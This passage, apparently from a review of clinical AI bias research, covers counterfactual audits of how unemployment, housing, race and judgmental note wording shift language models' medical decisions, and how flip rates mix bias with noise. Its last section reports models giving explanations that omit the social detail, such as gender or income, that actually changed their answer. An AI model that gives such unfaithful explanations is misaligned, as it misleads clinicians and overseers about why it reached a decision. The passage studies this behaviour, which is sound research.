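Guevara and colleagues used their counterfactual edits to test what happens when only the description of the patient changes, which comparisons of real male and female patients cannot show. Their test covered six kinds of social detail but not substance use. They had GPT-4 add a gender and one of four racial or ethnic descriptors (Asian, Black, white or Hispanic) to artificial sentences. This gave them 419 sentences with at least one social detail, including 253 with an adverse one.

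They ran each sentence with and without the descriptors and measured the flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's label changed. When the task was to label any social detail, the flip rate was 14.3% for their fine-tuned model and 21.5% for ChatGPT. For adverse details, it was 9.9% and 18.2%. Both differences between the models were statistically significant (p = 0.007 and p = 0.005).

There was much less evidence that particular groups were treated differently. When labelling any social detail, ChatGPT changed its labels significantly more often after a female descriptor was inserted than after a male one. No other comparison within a model was significant. Hispanic descriptors caused the most changes for any social detail and Black descriptors the most for adverse details, but with so few sentences per group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

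The flip rates probably overstate the effect of race and gender. Guevara and colleagues didn't insert neutral descriptors, such as "left-handed" or "tall", for comparison, and GPT-4 sometimes changed small words around the descriptor. They limited chance variation by setting the ChatGPT models' randomness to its minimum, but they didn't report how often the answers still changed when the same sentence was run twice. ChatGPT's labels changed most often for sentences about social support (27 of 48), which was also the category that the GPT models labelled least accurately. Many of the changes may therefore have come from sentences where almost any edit would have changed the label.

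Guevara and colleagues interpret the fine-tuned models' lower flip rates as a sign of less bias, but those models may simply change their answers less often after any rewording. None of the six labels concerns alcohol or drugs, so the experiment doesn't test whether adding "Black" to a drinker's note would make a model more likely to report drug use.

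## Does changing a patient's job, housing or race change the model's decision?

Changing a patient's housing often changes the model's decision, and changing race sometimes does. Much less is known about jobs. Nobody seems to have published a test that changes only a patient's job and measures whether a model then classifies their drinking differently, so the effect of the invented man's layoff is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on pain treatment, bowel complaints and emergency triage, in which researchers added a social label to a case and left the medical facts unchanged.

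### "Unemployed" in pain cases

The closest test concerns opioids. For Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, a language model wrote 1,000 short cases of acute pain, half of them in cancer patients, and two physicians checked them. Each case had 34 versions. One called the person simply "patient", and the others added a label such as "unemployed", "unhoused" or "Black". Ten language models then answered ten questions about every version. Three of the questions asked for a rating from 1 to 10 of the patient's addiction risk, drug-seeking risk and likely compliance with treatment, which the researchers combined:

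risk score = [addiction + drug-seeking + (10 − compliance)] / 3

For non-cancer patients without a label, the average ratings were 3.38, 2.54 and 7.39, which gives a risk score of 2.84. The labels changed it as follows:

| Label added | Change in risk score |
|---|---|
| Unhoused | +1.45 |
| White and unhoused | +1.40 |
| Black and unhoused | +1.19 |
| Low-income | +0.51 |
| Unemployed | +0.27 |
| Black and male | +0.07 |
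| White | −0.09 |
| High-income | −0.30 |

Each average covers 500 cases and ten models, so even a change of 0.07 is statistically significant, though it is too small for a doctor to notice. Some labels raised the score and others lowered it, so an extra word in the case can't by itself explain the changes.

The "unemployed" label raised the risk score by 0.27, or about a tenth. Some increase could be a fair use of evidence, since drug use disorder is about twice as common among unemployed adults as among full-time workers in the US national survey. We can't check whether 0.27 is the right increase because the scores aren't probabilities. But the relative sizes of the increases look wrong, because "low-income" raised the score almost twice as much as "unemployed", while in the survey poverty is less strongly linked to substance problems than unemployment is to drug problems.

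The risk score also combines addiction with compliance, meaning how likely the patient is to follow instructions. For unhoused patients, the compliance rating fell from 7.39 to 4.66, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the rise in their risk score. If the same is true of unemployed patients, the 0.27 mostly reflects lower compliance ratings and is only weak evidence that the models associate unemployment with addiction.

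The treatment advice didn't match the risk scores. Omar and colleagues report fewer opioid recommendations for unemployed and low-income patients but more for unhoused patients, whose risk scores were far higher. Caution about addiction would have reduced recommendations for both groups. The "middle-income" label also reduced opioid recommendations, slightly more than "low-income" did, so a stereotype about poor patients can't fully explain the results.

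The odds ratios in this study make the effects look bigger than they are. For patients labelled Black and unhoused, the odds ratio for an opioid recommendation was 1.73, but the share of cases with that recommendation rose only from 37.7% to 41.0%. The statistical model compares versions of the same case, and most cases probably got the same answer in every version, so a few borderline cases can produce a large odds ratio.

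### Stomach complaints and stress

The "unemployed" label had a clearer effect on psychological questions. In the non-cancer pain cases, it roughly doubled the odds that a model would attribute some of the pain to stress (odds ratio 2.19).

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for 100 invented cases of bowel and stomach complaints. Ten models answered four questions about 34 versions of each case. The "unemployed" label raised the odds of a mental health referral by 48%, with a plausible range of 21% to 81%. "Low-income" had almost the same effect, and "Black and unhoused" had a slightly larger one. If a model referred 20% of patients without a label, 48% higher odds would mean referring about 27% of those labeled unemployed.

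This result is the most relevant to the invented man with stomach pain and no job. A referral may be reasonable, because losing a job can make someone depressed. But the label doesn't show that the patient is distressed, and a doctor who reads "consider stress" may check less carefully for an ulcer or an inflamed pancreas. The researchers did not compare the ten models with one another, so one or two could account for much of the effect.

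### Homelessness and income in emergency cases

The best-known audit of social labels, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gave nine models 500 invented emergency cases. Each case appeared without a label and with each of 23 labels. The models chose from fixed answers on whether the case was urgent, which tests to run, whether to admit the patient, and whether to order a mental health assessment. This preprint was later published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the final version had 1,000 cases, 32 variations and more than 1.7 million outputs, and its main patterns were similar.

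Labels had the largest effects on recommendations for mental health assessments. The preprint reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, recommended an assessment 73% more often when patients were labeled unhoused than when the same patients had no label. It also reports a score difference of 0.84 on this yes-or-no question. The two figures are inconsistent if "no" counts as 0 and "yes" as 1, but either would be a very large effect.

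The effects on urgency were tiny by comparison. With all nine models combined, the labels "Black" and "unhoused" each raised the urgency score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or fewer than two extra urgent ratings per 100 cases.

Unhoused patients were also more likely to be recommended for admission. In Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, their admission score was 13.6% higher than without the "unhoused" label. High-income patients got more recommendations for advanced scans, while low-income patients more often got no further tests.

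Some of these changes are easier to defend than others. Housing is relevant to admission because a patient with nowhere to recover may need a hospital bed for an illness that another patient could manage at home. Income may affect whether a patient can pay for a scan, but it is not relevant to whether their symptoms require one, and the models' task was to choose the right test.

Omar and colleagues compared each answer only with the model's answer to the unlabelled case, so they couldn't show which decision was better for the patient.

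### Changes in triage

One audit, by Jarrett and colleagues (2026), did connect models' emergency triage decisions to what later happened to patients. It found that some details led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, list these details as psychiatric history, frequent visits, homelessness, age and substance use. Race, language and insurance status did not have this effect.

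Extraction errors are more worrying because substance use is on that list. Llama-3.1-70B wrongly reported drug use for many patients who only drank or smoked. If a hospital passed such an entry to a triage model, the error could lead to patients being seen in the wrong order. Nobody seems to have tested such a chain of models, so this is only a possibility.

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested a wider range of social details in children's emergency care. They took 352 real cases and added one line at a time, such as "uninsured" or "housing instability or homelessness". Ten open models then rated each case on the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The prompt told the models to ignore housing, insurance, substance use history and similar details.

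The models didn't always follow the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, changed its rating in 16.0% of comparisons. After the researchers fine-tuned it on triage cases, the rate fell to 5.3%. Larger models and medical models were not consistently more stable. When either version of Qwen2.5-7B changed its rating, the change averaged close to one level, so changes of two or more levels must have been rare.

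These rates combine many details, including how crowded the department was, so they don't measure the effect of housing alone. Employment wasn't among the details tested.

The original case had no line of additional context, so some changes may have come from adding any line, whatever it said. Comparing "stable permanent housing" with "housing instability or homelessness" would avoid this problem, because both versions would have the extra line.

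### Edits that change more than one thing

An audit can vary employment and still not isolate its effect. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested 32 details, including the type of job, by adding a favourable or unfavourable sentence to 220 emergency visits. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, then rated the urgency of each visit. Several of the sentences contained medical information as well as the intended detail:

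| Detail | Favourable version | Unfavourable version | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | "works a steady daytime office job with predictable hours" | "works irregular night shifts in manual labor and reports frequent fatigue" | A symptom |
| Living situation | "lives with family in a stable home environment" | "lives alone in an assisted facility and reports limited daily interaction" | Probable disability |
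| Insurance | "has comprehensive private insurance coverage" | "is uninsured and reports delaying care due to cost concerns" | Late treatment |

Fatigue can be a sign of anaemia, infection or heart disease, so a triage nurse might reasonably take it into account. If the model rated the night-shift worker as more urgent, we couldn't tell whether it was responding to the job or the fatigue. Both people in this pair have jobs, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of unemployment.

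About three quarters of the 32 details produced a statistically significant difference between the two versions, far more than chance would explain. But the unclean sentences make it hard to say how many of these differences show bias.

Other details moved the rating in the same direction whether the sentence was favourable or unfavourable. A model can react to a topic being mentioned at all, which is also the problem with the missing line in the children's audit. An employment test therefore needs to compare a note that says "unemployed" with one that says "employed", because leaving work out changes both whether the topic is mentioned and what the note says about it.

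Zhang also shows how arrival by ambulance can act as a proxy for race. The model treated it as a sign of severe illness, and at the same level of urgency, White patients in the hospital data were more likely than Black patients to arrive by ambulance. A model could therefore rate White patients as more urgent even if their notes never mentioned race, and an audit that edited only the word "Black" would miss this.

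In *Robust or Suggestible?*, Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025) asked two models whether cancer patients would suffer a particular side effect. The side effects came from real reports, so the right answer was always yes. GPT-4o, answering as a general practitioner, said yes for 63.9% of patients described as "unemployed or retired" and for 54.3% of those described as full-time workers.

That looks like an effect of employment, but the label groups a laid-off 30-year-old with a pensioner. The prompt also stated that the answer was "Yes" without the personal detail, then instructed the model to re-evaluate using that detail. The model may have changed its answer only because of this instruction. A hospital's prompt would be unlikely to draw attention to a patient's job like this.

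### How often does a model disagree with itself?

A flip rate is hard to interpret without the noise floor, which is the share of cases in which the output changes when the model runs the same input again.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured a model's noise floor, meaning how often its decisions differ when the input is identical. The model made six yes-or-no decisions per case in a simulated hospital visit, from triage to the final referral. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times and compared each decision across all 45 pairs of runs. The two decisions differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%.

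The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care but 17.9% for "controlled-substance caution", a warning to take care when prescribing drugs such as opioids. The prompt gave no criteria for issuing that warning, which may be why the answers were so unstable. "Is this patient at risk of alcohol misuse?" is similarly vague unless the prompt defines misuse, for example by an AUDIT score.

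A model can be fairly consistent and still have a floor of 17.9%. If it gives its usual answer 90% of the time, the chance that two runs disagree is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%.

Noise floors also differ between models, with overall rates ranging from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its rate. Setting the randomness to zero removed the disagreement in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computers, but a model hosted by an outside company still gave different answers across runs. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of the main model's noise.

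Sixteen cases is a small sample. A simulated visit also has several steps, so an early change can affect every later decision. A model that reads one note and gives one answer might vary less. A hospital would have to measure the baseline variation for its own model and prompt.

### A 20% flip rate that means little

Suppose a researcher runs a model on two versions of each of 1,000 notes, one saying "works in a warehouse" and the other "recently laid off from a warehouse job". If the model's alcohol-risk rating differs between the two versions for 200 of the notes, the flip rate is 20%, which seems like strong evidence that the job detail affects the rating.

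But suppose that 600 of the notes are clear, so the model rates each one the same way every time, and 400 are borderline, so it rates each one as high risk half the time. Two runs on the same borderline note will disagree half the time, which produces about 200 flips even if the layoff has no effect.

Now suppose the layoff does matter. It raises the chance of a high-risk rating on the borderline notes from 40% to 60%.

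| | Layoff has no effect | Layoff raises the risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Notes whose rating changes | 200 | 208 |
| Low risk when employed, high risk when laid off | 100 | 144 |
| High risk when employed, low risk when laid off | 100 | 64 |
| Extra patients rated high risk after the layoff | 0 | 80 |

The flip rate rises only from 20.0% to 20.8%, but the layoff puts 80 more people in the high-risk group, which an auditor who looked only at flip rates would miss.

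Bellibatlu and colleagues show why. If p₀ is the probability of a high-risk rating for the first version of a note and p₁ is the probability for the second, the two ratings differ when one is high and the other is low:

flip rate = p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀)

= ½[2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)²

The term in square brackets is the average noise floor of the two versions, and the last term is the square of the edit's effect. For the borderline notes in the second column, the floor is 48% and the effect adds 0.2², or 4 percentage points, which gives a flip rate of 52%, or 208 out of 400. Because the effect is squared, a small effect adds little to the flip rate. For example, an edit that raises the probability of a high-risk rating by 10 percentage points adds only 1 point.

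So the flip rate alone doesn't show whether a model is biased, even when it is high or close to the noise floor. The direction of the flips is much more informative. If the layoff has no effect, flips should go each way about equally often, as in the first column. In the second column, 144 went one way and 64 the other, which would almost never happen by chance. A McNemar test makes this comparison formally and needs only one run of each version.

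Counting the directions of change can also miss an effect. If the layoff raised the rating for men and lowered it for women, the changes could cancel out. Running each version of a note several times would reveal this but take more computation.

Noise can't explain the main results for homelessness in the pain and emergency studies. Random changes would mostly cancel out over hundreds of cases, but these changes went consistently in one direction.

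Noise matters more for studies that report only how many answers changed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) put a description such as "45-year-old Black male" in front of 150 medical exam questions and ran them through six models. The answer changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. This figure should not be read as the effect of race and sex, because it includes any changes that would have happened on a rerun and because some descriptions clashed with the question. The software used an age of 45 whenever it found no age to copy, even if the case was about a newborn.

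The wording of a case can change a model's answer even with randomness turned off. Choudhury and Saha (2026), in *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support*, tested three small models this way on medical questions retold in three patient voices. Even under the best conditions, the most accurate model got at least one version right and another wrong in 32% of cases. An edit to the job line is much smaller than a complete retelling, but it would still help to measure how often a neutral edit, such as replacing "warehouse" with "depot", changes the answer.

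### Race, stated outright or implied by a name

Audits that vary a patient's race have given mixed results. In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) inserted six racial groups and two sexes into emergency records and asked seven models to rate urgency. With a simple prompt, race had a statistically significant effect in five of the models but not in Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini.

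The largest effects didn't always disadvantage minorities. GPT-4o mini gave White men an average rating of 3.05, Black men 2.58 and Native Hawaiian women 2.38, where a lower number means more urgent. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, the significant effect of race disappeared in both Claude models they tested but remained in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

In pain care, most evidence on later models suggests the opposite. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* reports that GPT-4 and Gemini suggested the same opioid treatment for patients of different races and sexes. However, the study stated each patient's race explicitly. Developers train models to respond carefully when race comes up, so an explicit label might lead to a more guarded answer than a natural cue would.

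Young and Matthews tested the effect of race and sex by giving models cases of acute pain in which the patient was one of four races and either male or female. Some versions stated the race and sex, while others gave only a name that people associate with the group. The main cases used two names per group so that the effect of one unusual name wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of race. They compared every patient with a White man who had the same case, and used the same random seed for both to remove some of the noise.

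The researchers first tested four open models on six cases. They then ran 24 configurations of 17 models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on the same six cases and on 50 more that clinicians had written. None of the 1,386 comparisons in this larger study showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, the usual 5% threshold would produce about 69 false positives even if race and sex had no effect. The few differences that remained significant under a weaker correction, within a single model, favoured Black patients.

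The null result is strong for pain ratings. On the clinicians' cases, 237 of 238 comparisons ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale. The result is weaker for opioid prescribing, where the first study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. All the tests also used a single style of prompt.

The choice of model made far more difference than the patient's identity. The White man used for comparison got a high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another. A hospital that wants consistent pain treatment should probably worry about the choice of model first.

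This null result seems broadly consistent with the figures in the pain study by Omar and colleagues, although they conclude that models treat Black patients differently. Race had a much smaller effect than housing in that study. The "Black and male" label raised the risk score by 0.07, while "unhoused" raised it by 1.45, about twenty times as much. Adding "Black" to "unhoused" made the risk score lower than "unhoused" alone, though it slightly raised the odds of an opioid recommendation. Jarrett and colleagues also found harm from homelessness but not from race.

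One plausible explanation is that developers have worked harder to reduce bias around race than around housing or employment, because racial bias is better known. None of these studies tested that. Homelessness may also carry more medical information than race, in which case an accurate model should respond to it more.

Young and Matthews did not vary social history, so their result doesn't show whether a layoff would change a model's answer. They also didn't ask about alcohol.

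Young and Matthews, who used names as cues, cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. Notes can also describe the same employment situation in many ways, and "unemployed", "recently laid off", "between jobs" and "on disability" might have different effects. "On disability" also adds medical information. Judgmental wording could have its own effect.

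### What a test of the layoff would need

The missing experiment would take fairly little effort, because the Social History Annotated Corpus already marks mentions of work. For each suitable note, a researcher could write one version with a job and another without one, keeping everything else the same, including the alcohol line. Using several wordings for each version would guard against the effect of a single phrase.

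Some notes should state a quantity of alcohol, and others should say only "social drinker". If the layoff changes the rating just as much in both, the model is probably counting evidence twice.

The test would also need reruns of the unchanged note, a neutral edit, and an edit to the alcohol line that should raise the rating. Bellibatlu and colleagues include reruns and neutral edits in their published software.

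The number of notes needed depends on the noise. With a noise floor of 10%, a study would need about 900 pairs of notes for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point increase in the share of high-risk ratings due to a layoff, and a little over 300 pairs for a 5-point increase. The researcher should also ask each model what every note records about the patient's drinking and, separately, whether the patient is likely to have unhealthy alcohol use. Only the second answer could reasonably depend on the layoff.

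## Does judgmental wording about a patient change what models conclude?

Judgmental wording changes the treatment that models recommend. Two doctors can record the same job and the same drinking, but one writes that the patient "is a social drinker" and the other that he "claims to be a social drinker". In a 2026 experiment, nine language models recommended less intensive care when notes contained wording like the second. Nobody seems to have tested whether such wording also makes a model more likely to conclude that a patient has unhealthy alcohol use.

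### How trainee doctors respond

The 2026 experiment builds on an earlier one with people. In *Do Words Matter?* (2018, with a published correction), Goddu and colleagues randomly gave 413 medical students and junior doctors one of two notes about the same invented man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. In one note he "still has 10/10 pain", and in the other he is "insisting" that his pain is "still a 10".

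Readers of the judgmental note had more negative attitudes towards the patient, averaging 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, compared with 25.1 for readers of the neutral note. The junior doctors who read the judgmental note also treated his pain less aggressively, scoring 4.7 instead of 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7, a modest difference of about an eighth of the scale's range.

The two notes differed in about 20 places, and some of the changes went beyond tone. The judgmental note mentioned that the man had been with friends outside McDonald's and that his girlfriend wanted a bus token. These details hint at poverty, so the experiment can't separate a reaction to the doctor's tone from a reaction to the patient's circumstances.

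A later trial, *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees' Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders* (Sheth, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), randomised 366 medical students to read a neutral or stigmatizing account of a patient in opioid withdrawal. Students who read the stigmatizing version chose less effective treatment, but the effect was small. The wording explained only 1.3% of the variation in their choices.

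Judgmental wording may also affect what people remember. In *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes* (Wesevich, Langan and colleagues, 2024), 169 junior doctors and students listened to patient handovers and recalled the clinical facts less accurately after the biased ones. A language model has the whole note available when it answers, so any effect on its decisions probably doesn't come from poorer recall.

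It is harder to tell outside the laboratory whether the words themselves have any effect. *Deadly Stigma* (Singh, 2026) compared hospital patients just above and just below the weight threshold for obesity. Those just above it received less diagnostic effort, and among patients of the clinicians who used stigmatizing language most, both such language and deaths rose at the threshold. But these clinicians were also treating the patients they wrote about, so the language could be a sign of their attitudes and have had no effect on anyone who later read the notes.

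### Nine models and up to 21 phrases

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, ran the main experiment on language models. Clinicians wrote a neutral note for each of four invented patients, who had sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, alcohol-related cirrhosis, or fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain that no laboratory test can confirm. The researchers then replaced neutral phrases with judgmental ones of three types:

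| Type | Neutral phrase | Judgmental phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "range of motion testing is limited by discomfort" | "poor effort with range of motion testing" |
| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |
| Maligning | "based on his own research, he believes he may have fibromyalgia" | "based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" |

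Each patient had 15 versions of the note. One was neutral, nine contained one, four or seven phrases of a single type, and five mixed the types, with between 1 and 21 phrases. The researchers made 128 variants of every version by changing details such as name, age, gender and race. Four patients and nine models gave a total of 69,120 treatment decisions.

The models chose from four options. For the man with cirrhosis, these were stressing the importance of following treatment (scored 0), admitting him to hospital to remove excess fluid (50), referring him for a liver transplant assessment (50), or both admitting and referring him (100).

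All nine models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tended to recommend less care when the notes contained judgmental wording. A single phrase produced a statistically significant change, and treatment scores fell further as the researchers added more phrases. Expressions of doubt lowered the scores most. Recommended care fell most for the fibromyalgia patient and least for the sickle cell patient. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed their recommendations most, and GLM-5.0 changed its least.

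Huang and colleagues show the sizes of these shifts only in charts, and they rank the effects in the text without giving numbers. The 128 variants are near-copies of text about only four patients, so the evidence is narrower than it looks. The one-phrase result seems to rest on only a few phrases for each patient, and other phrases might have no effect.

Wording affected treatment far more than the patient's race, gender or age did, as measured by Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. The small effect of race fits the null result that Young and Matthews found for pain treatment. But comparing wording with race is uneven, because changing a patient's race alters a few words, while the judgmental notes have up to 21 altered phrases. Judging by the New York records, real notes rarely contain that many judgmental phrases.

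### The question about alcohol

The models also filled in a ten-question scale developed to measure clinicians' attitudes towards patients with sickle cell disease. The closest the experiment comes to classifying alcohol risk is a question about how likely the patient was to "abuse drugs, including alcohol".

Huang and colleagues report only the total for all ten questions, not the result for the one about alcohol and drugs. The total fell for every model and every patient, but it could fall sharply without any change in that answer, because most of the other questions cover things like respect, empathy and whether the patient is frustrating to treat. The researchers have published the models' raw outputs, so someone could calculate the result for the alcohol and drugs question without rerunning the experiment.

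The note about the man with knee pain would be the cleanest test, because neither version mentions alcohol or drug use. The man with cirrhosis has a history of alcohol problems in both versions. Only the judgmental version describes the sickle cell patient as "narcotic dependent", and a model could reasonably treat that as relevant to the question.

Huang and colleagues also conclude that judgmental wording damages a model's underlying representation of the patient, even when its treatment decision stays the same. Their data don't establish this, because they measured answers to a questionnaire and didn't examine the models' internal workings.

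### Did only the wording change?

The neutral and judgmental versions of the cases have the same vital signs and laboratory results but differ in some other facts, although Huang and colleagues say they changed only the framing. A man who "sometimes" needs extra oxycodone in the neutral note "frequently overuses" it in the judgmental one. In the neutral note, the fibromyalgia patient hopes that medication will let him exercise, but in the judgmental one he refuses to try exercise unless he gets it. These phrases add clinical information, so they aren't purely stigmatizing language.

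Some of the phrases also introduce social details. In the neutral sickle cell note, the man "moved to a new apartment", while in the judgmental one the housing authority moved him. Models responded strongly to homelessness in the pain and emergency studies, so they might respond to public housing too. The neutral notes aren't always neutral, since one calls the patient "understandably frustrated".

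These factual changes weaken the dose-response result. Adding more judgmental phrases usually changes more facts, so recommended care would fall with each addition even if tone had no effect on the models.

The line about drinking in the cirrhosis note is a purer example. In the neutral version, the man has been abstinent for 18 months. In the judgmental version, he "claims to have remained abstinent". The word "claims" would matter for a transplant if his doctor had grounds for doubt, but the note gives none. The sensible response to doubt would be to order a blood test, which can detect recent heavy drinking, but this wasn't among the four options.

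Less care was probably worse for this man, because his laboratory results give a score of about 16 on MELD, a standard measure of liver disease severity, and doctors usually consider a transplant assessment from about 15. Whether less care was worse in the knee case is much less clear. Continuing the current treatment scored 0 and ordering both a scan and a surgical referral scored 100, but many doctors would reasonably stay with physiotherapy for a knee with no significant swelling. A lower score there could mean that the model had avoided an unnecessary scan.

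The experiment also lacks a neutral rewording for comparison, though random sensitivity to wording wouldn't push nine models in the same direction.

### When the patient's own tone changes

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording affects physicians' decisions. They rewrote patients' accounts of their symptoms to sound more emotional or more uncertain, and in other versions changed or removed the patient's gender. Ten physicians and five models then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

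On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority decision 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the individual physicians did (90.5%). When the patients sounded more emotional, accuracy fell by 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and 16 points for Qwen2.5-32B.

Some rewrites may have changed the medical picture, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority decision had stayed the same. Averaged over the changes in tone and gender, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. The physicians' accuracy changed by less than a point, as expected, because the researchers had selected cases on which the physicians were stable. The models' losses are more informative because the physicians saw no reason to decide these cases differently.

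In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, an earlier dataset from the same group, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in older models. The four models they tested were more sensitive to gender and language style than human readers, although the readers were medical students. The students were more easily swayed than the models by summaries that a language model had written, and recommended fewer tests and more care at home when they read them.

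In the 2026 experiment, most models already recommended more unnecessary care than the physicians did, and the rewrites often led them to recommend even more. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, judgmental wording by clinicians had the opposite effect. This difference makes it less likely that models recommend less care whenever a note departs from plain medical prose. What the wording implies about the patient probably matters, though the two experiments used different models and cases.

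### Reasoning and rewriting

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies, each on the model that had changed its recommendations most for a given patient. One was to raise the model's reasoning setting to high, since the main experiment had turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum. This reduced the loss of care but didn't eliminate it, and the benefit shrank as the number of judgmental phrases grew. For the man with cirrhosis, whose case they tested on Gemini, the benefit nearly disappeared at the highest numbers of phrases. A hospital that lets its model reason might still see a smaller effect than the main results suggest.

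The other remedy had the model rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding. The instructions defined doubt, blame and maligning, and required the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. Rewriting helped less than reasoning, and neither remedy improved the attitude scores much.

Huang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise stigmatizing language even though it influences them. That may be true, but the rewriting test can't show it, because even a perfect rewrite would not restore the neutral note. For example, if "sometimes" overuses oxycodone in the neutral note became "frequently" in the judgmental version, a model that follows its instructions has to keep "frequently", and it has no access to the original wording. Factual differences between the notes may therefore explain some of the care that rewriting failed to restore. Comparing the rewritten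 notes with the originals, phrase by phrase, would show how much judgmental wording the models had left in.

### Separating the wording from the fact

A cleaner test could start with one sentence about drinking. Suppose the man with stomach pain told his doctor how much he drinks, and the doctor might have written either of these:

> He reports drinking two beers on Saturdays.

> He claims he only drinks two beers on Saturdays.

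Both sentences record the same amount of drinking. Under AUDIT-C, he scores 2 points for drinking about once a week and none for the other two questions, so his total is below the cut-off of 4 for men. If a model's answers to the two notes differ by more than its noise floor, the difference would come from the wording.

Like the layoff test, this one also needs a change of fact for comparison:

| | Neutral wording | Judgmental wording |
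|---|---|---|
| AUDIT-C score of 2 | "He reports drinking two beers on Saturdays." | "He claims he only drinks two beers on Saturdays." |
| AUDIT-C score of 11 | "He reports drinking eight beers every night." | "He admits he drinks eight beers every night." |

A model's risk rating should rise steeply from the top row to the bottom and differ little between columns. The amount it extracts should be the same in both columns.

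A doctor may have a good reason to write "claims", such as the man smelling of alcohol at nine in the morning. In that case the note should state what the doctor noticed: "He reports drinking two beers on Saturdays. Smelled of alcohol on arrival." A model can then use the observation as evidence, and the next doctor can judge how much weight to give it.

Judgmental wording might matter more when the note is vague. Huang and colleagues suggest that fibromyalgia produced the largest shift because the models had few objective findings to rely on. If they are right, "claims to be a social drinker" could change a rating more than "claims he only drinks two beers on Saturdays", because "social drinker" doesn't specify an amount.

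Attributing a statement to the patient doesn't always express doubt. Only the patient can report pain, and the same is usually true of drinking. *Beyond Words*, a 2026 paper on teaching medical students about documentation, contrasts a patient who arrives "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain", and suggests that the second phrase may convey suspicion. In social histories, however, "denies alcohol use" is a routine way to record that the patient said no. Because the phrase is routine, even a small effect of "denies" would reach far more patients than an effect of "claims", so a test should compare "denies alcohol use" with "does not drink".

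## Do a model's explanations reveal that it used a social detail?

A model's explanations don't reliably reveal that it used a social detail. In several experiments, a detail such as a person's gender or income changed a language model's answer, but the model's explanation never mentioned it. Models also cite details that made no difference to their answers. If a model rates the invented man at high risk of alcohol misuse and cites his abdominal pain and vague drinking history, his doctor can't conclude that the layoff played no part.

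A faithful explanation identifies the factors that influenced the model's output. If a model rated the man as high risk because of the layoff and gave the layoff as its reason, its explanation would be faithful even though the rating was biased. The explanation would still be useful because the doctor could see the bias and discount the rating.

### Comparing causes with stated reasons

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of an unfaithful explanation. They asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited skills and age but never gender.

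To measure this more generally, the researchers calculate two numbers for each detail in a question. One is its causal effect, meaning how much the model's answers change when they edit or remove the detail:

causal effect = average over edits of Σ P(y | edited) × ln[P(y | edited) / P(y | original)]

The sum runs over the possible answers y and is zero if an edit leaves the answers unchanged. The effect would be 0.08 if an edit raised the share of "high risk" answers from 50% to 70%, and 0.37 if it raised the share from 50% to 90%.

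The other number is the share of explanations that imply the detail mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across all the details in a question, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

One of their questions describes two volunteers at a bake sale. A low-income man asks for help with the measurements while a rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model must say which of them is "generally incompetent", or answer that this can't be determined. For GPT-4o, the results were:

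| Detail | Causal effect | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Which man was rich | 0.64 | 0% |

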